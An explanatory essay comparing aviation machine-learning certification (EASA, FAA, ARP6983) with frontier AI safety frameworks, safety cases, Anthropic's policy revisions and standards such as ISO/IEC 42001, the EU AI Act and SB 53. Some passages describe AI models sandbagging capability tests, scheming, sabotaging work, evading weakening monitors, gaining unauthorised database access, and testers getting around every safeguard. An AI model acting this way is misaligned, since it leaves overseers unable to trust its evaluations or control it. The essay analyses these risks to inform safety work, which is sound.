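EASA published a concept paper on machine learning in December 2021 and a much fuller one in March 2024. Both work as interim standards. EASA wrote that the 2024 paper was not "definitive or detailed guidance", but that applicants could use it until there were rules. EASA can also apply the paper's objectives to a particular project, much as it would apply a special condition.

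The papers introduce "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the training process and to show that the network performs well enough on new inputs.

| Under DO-178C | For a trained network |
|---|---|
| Refine the requirements until someone can write the code | Define the conditions in which the network will operate, and what the data must contain |
| Trace the code to the requirements | Trace the data to their source, and the network to the data and training that produced it |
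| Measure how much of the code the tests exercise | Check that the data cover the defined conditions in realistic proportions |
| Test against the requirements | Do this too, but also test on independent data and show that the results should hold for new inputs |

EASA calls the defined conditions the operational design domain. For a camera that helps pilots land, these conditions might include ranges for altitude, time of day, brightness and blur from vibration. The data have to cover all these ranges, including difficult combinations such as low sun and fog. The developer also has to show that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not change the network's output too much.

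This gives a reviewer something definite to check, but only for conditions that somebody thought to list. A list of altitudes and brightness levels would not have revealed the problem with the cone. EASA admits that nobody can specify every background in an image, and suggests statistical methods that compare whole images instead. EASA also expects the system to detect inputs outside its domain during flight, and accepts that developers may have to limit the remaining risk by other means.

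### Showing that a network generalises

EASA's hardest objective to meet is probably the one that requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound is an upper limit on how much worse a network may perform in service than it did in training.

One classical bound depends on the number of training examples, $N$, and on the network's VC dimension, $d$. This is the largest number of examples that a network of that design could fit however someone labelled them, so it measures how flexible the design is. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the error rate in service and the error rate in training is less than

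$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 10,000, the developer has a million training examples, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The bound is then 0.23, so a network that made errors on 1% of its training examples might make them on 24% of inputs in service. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the developer would need about 1.2 billion examples. Large networks have much higher VC dimensions, and EASA concedes that the bounds for them are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

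The developer can instead keep a separate set of test examples. Since these play no part in training, the flexibility of the network no longer matters. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the number of test examples needed to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one is

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 15{,}000.$$

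This is far more practical, but it works only if the test examples resemble what the network will meet in service. EASA also warns that engineers who change the network after a poor result may need a new test set, just as fixing a program restarts the count of failure-free hours.

Even a very good test result is modest by aviation's standards. By the zero-failure rule, a company needs 300,000 hours of testing without a failure to support the failure rate regulators tolerate for Level C software. It might manage this in a realistic simulator. At Level A, where such testing is infeasible, regulators of ordinary software rely on a development process with a decades-long service record, but methods for training neural networks have no such record in aircraft.

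### Two kinds of level

EASA grades AI by how much authority it has.

| AI level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with information or advice from the system |
| 2 | The system may choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it |
| 3 | The system, with a person monitoring remotely or not at all |

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for background analysis that is not used in decisions.

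These grades are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept networks only at assurance level C or below, and only at level D if the developer trained them on unlabelled data. It would not accept any network that kept learning in service.

### The FAA's approach and a real application

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap, as The Air Current noted. The roadmap states that industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI" and that uncertainty about which methods are acceptable keeps products off the market. It sets out principles but no detailed objectives. The FAA planned to use its existing rules wherever they worked, approve methods for real projects case by case, and develop general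 guidance from that experience.

Like EASA, the FAA wants to begin with networks that stay fixed once in service. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming", but the FAA insists that AI is a tool and cannot be a copilot. One reason is that a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a person would, and may be unsure who is responsible for what.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one application that has been through the FAA's process. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, wanted to use a small neural network in place of a computationally demanding algorithm in a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose the function because little could go wrong. It was at Level D, and the pilot could ignore its advice.

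Collins claimed that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability within a defined operating domain. It submitted a white paper describing:

- the network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate;
- where the training data came from, how the company had selected them, and how it had trained the network;
- test results for the trained network.

The FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could show compliance with its airworthiness rules. It recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which settles how one applicant will handle a new certification question, and applied the agreement to several of its equipment standards. It did not relax the level of assurance, even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

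Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that companies can certify new machine learning methods under existing processes. This is a little optimistic. One of the three works for Collins, and the approval they describe covers only a means of compliance, which comes before approval of a finished product. They also give no figures for the network's accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell how good the evidence had to be.

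The case was also about as easy as possible. Collins already had an algorithm that supplied the right answers, so it could presumably generate as many test examples as it liked. No such algorithm exists for recognising a helicopter. DO-178C also does not require developers to measure code coverage or trace source code to detailed requirements at Level D, so Collins avoided two of the worst mismatches.

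### The joint standard

Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee first examined the shortcomings of the existing standards and published its findings in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The new standard would add a layer for machine learning between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, which would stay as they are.

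SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, describes a first edition that covers only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service, at Level C or below. Even with this narrow scope, a ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked examples due six months later.

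Both regulators took part in the drafting, and both had doubts about the result. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thought the draft focused too much on how a company develops a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. In 1991, Johnson and Butler made a similar complaint about the FAA's own reliance on process. The complaint is stronger for neural networks, because there is still so little evidence about which training processes produce safe ones. But measurements alone cannot support the targets for the most critical functions.

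EASA worried more about the timetable, because the EU's AI Act required it to write rules and the standard might not be ready in time. It went ahead without the standard. Its terms of reference base the rulemaking on the 2024 concept paper, and it published its first proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded by September. EASA plans a second proposal that will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

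EASA is therefore turning provisional guidance into rules before anyone has much experience using it. There is some risk that the rules will be fixed too early, although EASA plans to put much of the detail into acceptable means of compliance, which allow alternatives. It is also still extending the guidance. In June 2026 it released a draft of a third concept paper, with comments closing in August. According to EASA (2026), the draft covers advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

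The FAA has moved more slowly on general guidance. In 2024, according to Urban Air Mobility News, it expected to issue a policy statement by the end of the year asking applicants to tell it early about any use of AI. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject.

### Starting where failure matters least

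Both regulators want to start with functions that can do little harm and move to more critical ones as they gain experience. This is sensible when nobody knows how far to trust the evidence. If the FAA has misjudged the cruising-altitude network, an airline may waste some fuel, whereas a similar mistake about a network that guides a landing could destroy an aircraft.

The policy holds back some of the uses that might improve safety most. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that machine learning will help helicopter crews see obstacles in poor visibility and will automatically recalculate a safe path. A company could offer the obstacle detector as an advisory aid, but a version that recalculates the path automatically might well fall under Level A or B, for which the committee had not agreed any guidance. EASA also does not let a developer avoid its limit by assigning the network a lower level just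 because it is part of a larger system.

Developers therefore have a strong reason to leave the decision to the pilot. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes an AI aid for cockpit decisions, told customers that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". But EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. If an advisory system is nearly always right, pilots may come to trust it too much, which could make it more dangerous than its assurance level suggests.

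It is also unclear how much regulators will learn from the easy cases. Years of good altitude recommendations would show that a company can manage its data and keep a network unchanged in service, but would provide very little evidence about whether a camera system can recognise a runway in fog. The altitude record will be informative only if somebody checks the recommendations, since a pilot who follows a slightly poor one may never notice.

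Regulators can study critical functions without approving them, and the FAA is paying for such work. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report by GE researchers, examines how to assure a network at Level A. In its approach, the developer argues that the system has a few general properties instead of meeting a fixed list of objectives. If this approach works, the developer will have to write the kind of explicit safety argument that the committees behind DO-178 mostly left out.

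## What frontier AI developers claim about safety, 2023 to 2026

While aviation regulators were deciding whether a small neural network could recommend a cruising altitude, AI companies were releasing far larger networks to the public for almost any use, with no agreed standard to meet. The companies first published promises about what they would do if a model became dangerous, along with reports on individual models. From 2024, researchers proposed that the companies also write safety cases.

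### Frameworks and model reports

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined the first sets of safeguards in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined, because it did not yet know what they would need to cover. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models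 reached the next level of capability.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before an international summit the following year. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reported that four had done so by October 2024.

Conditional promises are a reasonable way to prepare for dangers that nobody can describe yet. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and interpreted the results itself. An early critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, argued that companies should have started from existing methods of managing AI risk.

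Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain a simple safety argument, that the model is too weak to do serious harm. A full safety case would also have to show that the company followed its framework and explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release. A framework without that explanation leaves out the safety argument, as DO-178B mostly did.

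### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. They compared an AI model to a robber and asked why the robber would not steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | Why the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
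| Control | The robber is in jail | It could not cause one under the developer's restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security service vouches for the diamond | A credible AI adviser judges it to be safe |

They expected developers to start with inability arguments and move down the table as models became more capable. Evidence is harder to find for the arguments further down. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments but had no well-established methods for the other three kinds.

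Nobody had settled how safe a model should be, either. Clymer and colleagues' example of an acceptable limit was a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while the model is in use. Buhl and colleagues' example was a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The two papers define the harm slightly differently, but for a model in use for one year, the limits differ by a factor of 10,000. By the zero-failure rule, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to demonstrate the stricter one.

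### "The model cannot do this"

A developer may want to claim that its model cannot help a terrorist build a biological weapon, but testing this directly would be dangerous. In the method that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how a terrorist might use the model, such as by asking it for detailed instructions. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer tests that any model capable of giving such instructions should pass. Clymer and colleagues' examples include a set of questions about weapon development, with a pass mark of 50%.

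A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the testers did not know how to get it out. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of good answers, and tests it again. In an invented example, the model scores 30% before fine-tuning and 38% afterwards. If the developer estimates that better prompts and tools could add 7 points over the next year, the model should reach 45% at most, which leaves a 5-point margin of safety below a threshold of 50%.

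The claim also depends on several assumptions that the score cannot establish.

| What the developer assumes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| A model that fails the questions cannot help build a weapon | It answers exam questions badly but helps with practical problems |
| Fine-tuning reveals what the model can do | The examples are too few, or the model deliberately does badly |
| The model will stay below the pass mark while in use | Users connect it to new tools, or someone retrains a copy |
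| The red team is about as inventive as real attackers | An attacker finds a use that nobody tested |

Developers have had trouble with these assumptions. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In the October 2024 entry, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the margin of safety its policy required, because it could not confidently predict how much models would improve. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which was plausible mainly because the models of 2024 were still fairly weak. The same lapses would matter more as models improve.

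Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of evidence as potentially strong but unlikely to last. A model that could do half the paid mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

### After a model passes the tests

If the developer's next model scores 60%, the inability argument fails, but the model is not necessarily dangerous. The red team chose questions that a dangerous model would be able to answer, and a harmless model might answer them too, just as a student who passes a written exam on surgery may not be able to operate. The developer then has no good argument that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

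Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly. It could therefore "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", but the results were not strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology well beyond PhD level, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

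Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time they end. An aircraft maker can keep its software unchanged while it tests, but an AI company that did so would fall behind its competitors.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic then had to argue that its safeguards would stop a terrorist from getting help from the model, rather than that the model could not provide such help.

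The evidence for the new claim is mixed. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours within one generation of models, an increase of roughly 40 times. But they still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. These results show that safeguards make misuse harder, but not that they prevent it. AISI's testers are presumably more skilled than most attackers, but as Clymer and colleagues point out, the users of a popular model may together spend far more effort on breaking it than its testers did.

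The same thing has started to happen with other dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the work people gave it.

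### Evidence that gets weaker

A developer that can no longer claim its model is unable to cause harm may instead claim that it can control the model. For example, it might use a second AI model to monitor the first model's actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. However, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that control arguments also assume a limit on the model's abilities, because the developer has a red team attack the safeguards and treats the team's best attack as the worst the model could do. That assumption is hard to defend once the model is about as capable as human experts.

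The monitoring may also stop working well. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's own tests of models before their release. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated when it warned of the problem in May.

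A developer's safety case could therefore contain a sound control argument for one model that no longer holds for the next, even with every safeguard still in place. The indicators that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars suggest a partial remedy. A developer could regularly plant examples of misbehaviour, measure how many the monitor catches, and withdraw the claim if the figure falls too low. But the planted examples would have to resemble what a capable model would try, which brings back the problem with the red team.

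### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Their main objection is that, in AI safety cases, developers test a finished model, find nothing alarming and conclude that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft engine is safe mostly because of decisions that engineers made while designing it, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to argue in the same way from their earlier decisions, such as how they chose the training data, and to maintain the argument until they retire the model.

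Buhl and colleagues had already recommended much of this. They say developers should sketch the safety case while designing the model, use the sketch to choose safeguards, and update it after release if, for example, someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion too brief. Their criticism applies better to Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately focused on deployment decisions.

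Arguing from design is also harder in AI than in aviation. Engineers can calculate how a fan blade's shape affects its strength, but nobody can reliably calculate how a choice of training data will affect a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, used to reduce scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. They treat it as an example of reducing risk through the way developers build a model, but OpenAI and Apollo had to test the trained model to find out that the method worked.

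Evidence about a model's design would help evaluators interpret its test scores. If a developer removed information about weapons from the training data, it would have a reason to expect a low score on questions about weapons. A low score would then be less likely to mean that the model was hiding what it knew.

Feakins and colleagues give their own worked example, covering development, release and later use. In the part about weapons, the developer accepts that it cannot remove all dangerous information from the training data. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further training because the first kind is imperfect, and decides whether to accept the risk that remains. This is more complete than an argument from test scores alone. But Feakins and colleagues do not estimate how much risk each step removes, so the developer would still be guessing when it decided whether to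 accept the remaining risk.

They also object to how AI researchers use the notation. Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in which an argument connects each claim to its evidence. One sketch about hacking instead puts the evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", so a reader cannot see why a set of test results would justify such a sweeping claim.

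Their objection to turning safety arguments into fixed rules is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues had suggested such "hard standards" where appropriate, because clear rules make it easier to hold developers to account. One of their examples is Anthropic's rule that it must take certain measures to secure a model's weights if the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. The argument behind the rule is that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors it well enough. Clymer and colleagues wanted people to state the argument behind each rule, so that if monitoring became unreliable, for example, readers could see that the rule needed to change.

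### Whether safety cases distort people's reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raises a more basic objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Greenblatt argues that people who have to write a safety case start looking for reasons to call the model safe, that the company will want the case to make it look good, and that it will very likely go ahead even if nobody can write a convincing one.

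Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides. Each report would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views, and dangers that the evidence cannot rule out. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company would review the report and comment publicly, including on anything the company had removed before publication.

The post also gives a serious counterargument, which is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. When evidence is scarce, a regulator who requires proof of safety will tell the company to stop, while one who requires proof of danger will let it continue. Companies can also avoid looking for evidence that would reflect badly on them. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects them to respond with poor safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws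 would be enough to stop them. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, from January 2025, Greenblatt suggests that a demanding case might have to show, for example, that the total chance of the company ever causing an existential catastrophe is less than 0.25%.

Two readers who replied to *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* raised good points. One doubted that giving the document a different title would make employees more willing to write about extreme dangers. The other suggested that safety cases would work differently if someone actually evaluated them and could stop the research.

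Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has described safety cases done badly, which safety engineers already call "paper safety". A proper safety case should gather evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair description of good practice, but a company following it would still be under pressure to reach a convenient conclusion. The Nimrod's safety case was worthless even though it came from a military aviation industry with long experience of the method.

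Clymer and colleagues had proposed a way to counter that pressure. Outside experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and the regulator would read it alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. However, they note that the proposal there was to replace safety cases with risk cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using both. Greenblatt accepts a similar arrangement, in which the company includes a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

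### How Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic revised its policy several times before it dropped its promise to pause. In October 2024 it lengthened the time between its main rounds of tests from three months to six. It had just missed the old deadline by three days, and said that short deadlines led to rushed, poorer tests. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Both changes were defensible, since better tests kept appearing, but they made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept its commitments.

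In May 2025, about a week before announcing stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement that came with them. The company no longer had to protect a model's weights from certain employees with access to the systems that handle them. Anthropic called the revision minor. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, was not sure it was, and objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute".

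The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic had written in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if its competitors do not.

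Anthropic gave three reasons for not keeping the promise. The "zone of ambiguity" had made it hard to persuade others that the risks were high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

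Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

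This argument could be correct, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. The old promise also mattered most when competitors were moving ahead, because a company without close competitors loses little by waiting. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also commits to delaying if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so.

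The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The policy did lead Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have put off, so the critics who concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless go too far. But they are right that outsiders cannot rely on a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. By contrast, an aircraft maker that finds DO-178C too expensive can propose another means of compliance, but the regulator has to accept it.

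Anthropic added some ways for outsiders to check its claims. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, much as Greenblatt had suggested, and each report assesses the overall risk from its models. It must get an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In February it said its models did not yet require outside review, although it was already running trials of such reviews.

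The company may also defend a decision to go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already create. If the total risk is high, it has to say so in the report, but this argument is still easier to make when other developers are less careful.

If a frontier model caused a disaster, its developer might not be able to defend itself in court by showing that its competitors had been no more careful. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver and lost its cargo. Most tugboats had no radio either, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo, so the court did not accept common practice as a defence.

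## Attempts to write frontier AI standards, 2024 to 2026

A court could more easily judge whether a frontier AI developer took reasonable care if it had a standard to compare the developer's conduct with. Standards committees, governments and developers have been trying to write one. As of early December 2026, none has settled how safe a frontier model must be or which tests would show that it is.

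| Document | Who writes it | Legal force | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee | Voluntary | How a company manages AI |
| EU harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Voluntary, but following them creates a presumption of conformity | Mostly unfinished |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | A voluntary way to meet binding duties | Goals, with limits that developers set |
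| SB 53 | California's legislature | Binding | A duty to disclose a safety framework and follow it |
| White House commitment | The White House and six companies | Voluntary | Internal controls and audits |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary | General promises |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | None yet | Probably methods of testing and reporting |

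### A certificate for the company

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. A company that follows it writes a policy on AI, decides who is responsible for what, assesses the risks of its systems, and regularly reviews and improves these arrangements. An outside auditor can then certify the company.

The standard lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could both be certified even if one spends months testing its models for dangerous knowledge of biology and the other decides after a short review that the risk is low. The safety management audit that Aurora publicised for its driverless trucks had the same limitation.

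A certificate for a company may stay useful longer than one for a model. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, report that developers change language models so often that a certificate for one model might soon lose its value. A company's way of managing risk probably changes more slowly.

Some companies, including Anthropic, have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but the interviewees described this as an exception. Few companies follow international AI standards, partly because they have so many similar documents to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry group), the engineering consortium MLCommons and several government institutes publish guidance that works much like a standard and comes out faster. Nobody keeps public figures on which companies follow which standards, so the interviewees' impression is hard to check.

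### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk uses. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

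Companies were therefore about to face legal requirements without the standards that were meant to explain how to meet them. The EU responded by postponing the requirements:

- for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027;
- for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council of the EU approved them later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

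In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not change. But the missing standards were a real problem, and the committees can use the extra time to finish them. Meanwhile, people such as job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

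The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, three years and five months after the Commission's request. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company manages its work, specifically the quality of its AI systems. It probably covers management because a committee can agree that a company should keep records and investigate complaints without agreeing how accurate a hiring program must be.

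### The code of practice for general-purpose models

None of the postponed deadlines was specifically for frontier models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Yet by October 2026 it had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these models.

The Commission instead refers developers to a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. The chapter on safety applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its model meets that level. The approach is goal-based, and the report is quite close to a safety case. As with UL 4600, two developers could set very different risk limits and both follow the code.

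A developer can use the code to show that it has met its legal duties, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Without that presumption, the developer still has to persuade the authorities. This limit is sensible because the code has not gone through a formal standards process, but it also gives developers less reason to sign. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless describes itself as the first American company to sign.

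### California's disclosure law

In September 2025 California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. It sets no limit on risk and requires no particular test.

Most of the covered developers already had frameworks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the testing organisation METR, 20 companies had promised to publish one and 12 had done so by December 2025. SB 53 makes the promise enforceable in California, where the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

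SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so in February 2026 the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Developers may also avoid making demanding promises because they could be fined for breaking them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but people may be harmed while they wait for better evidence. SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, which legislators can use to write better rules later.

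SB 53 improves on the voluntary self-assessments that American regulators requested from driverless car companies, because it makes disclosure compulsory and gives government bodies some power to verify what companies claim.

But disclosure is easier to require than to check. Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They mention models that have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer might not have to report such a case, because most of the incident categories in California's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The state could then miss the kind of early warning that UL 4600's leading indicators are meant to provide.

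The report's generally favourable view deserves some caution. One of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the group that first proposed the approach to California and has since joined Anthropic. The report is also mainly a guide to implementing SB 53, and the law is too new for anyone to show that it has made models safer.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. OpenAI supports them and hopes Congress will eventually turn the states' common requirements into a national law. It also wants that law to override state rules on frontier safety. A single set of rules would be simpler to follow, but if Congress chose weaker rules, states could no longer enforce stricter ones.

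### What the study of fairness standards found

Roberts and Ziosi used their 50 interviews to examine the narrower question of whether international standards can make language models fairer. They chose fairness because it is a relatively mature subject in AI governance. If committees struggle with it, they will probably find newer problems harder.

Fairness is easiest to measure when a program makes a simple decision. American officials use a "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate may indicate discrimination. If a program selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is

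$$\frac{30/100}{50/100} = 0.6,$$

so an employer would have to look into it. But one interviewee said that a system following this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain, because British equality law is different. An international committee therefore cannot simply adopt the rule.

Existing standards are mostly written for programs that sort people or things into categories. A language model makes the problem harder because it writes text. If it describes engineers as men in most of its stories, there is no selection rate to calculate, and people may disagree about the right proportion.

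The interviewees also described problems with the committees. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write. A committee that started a three-year project when Anthropic published its first framework, in September 2023, would have finished in September 2026. By then Anthropic had rewritten the framework several times, and its models had passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly.

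Opening the committees to more people made them slower, because newcomers sometimes reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that company representatives work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some large companies also place experts on several national committees. Since each country has one vote, this gives a company influence over several votes.

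Other AI companies hardly took part. Interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent, although OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* now lists the ISO/IEC committee on AI among the groups the company contributes to.

### Settled issues for committees, new ones for faster bodies

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should stick to "trailing-edge" issues that people already broadly agree on, such as how a company should organise its risk management. They recommend that faster institutions, such as MLCommons and the government institutes, write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues.

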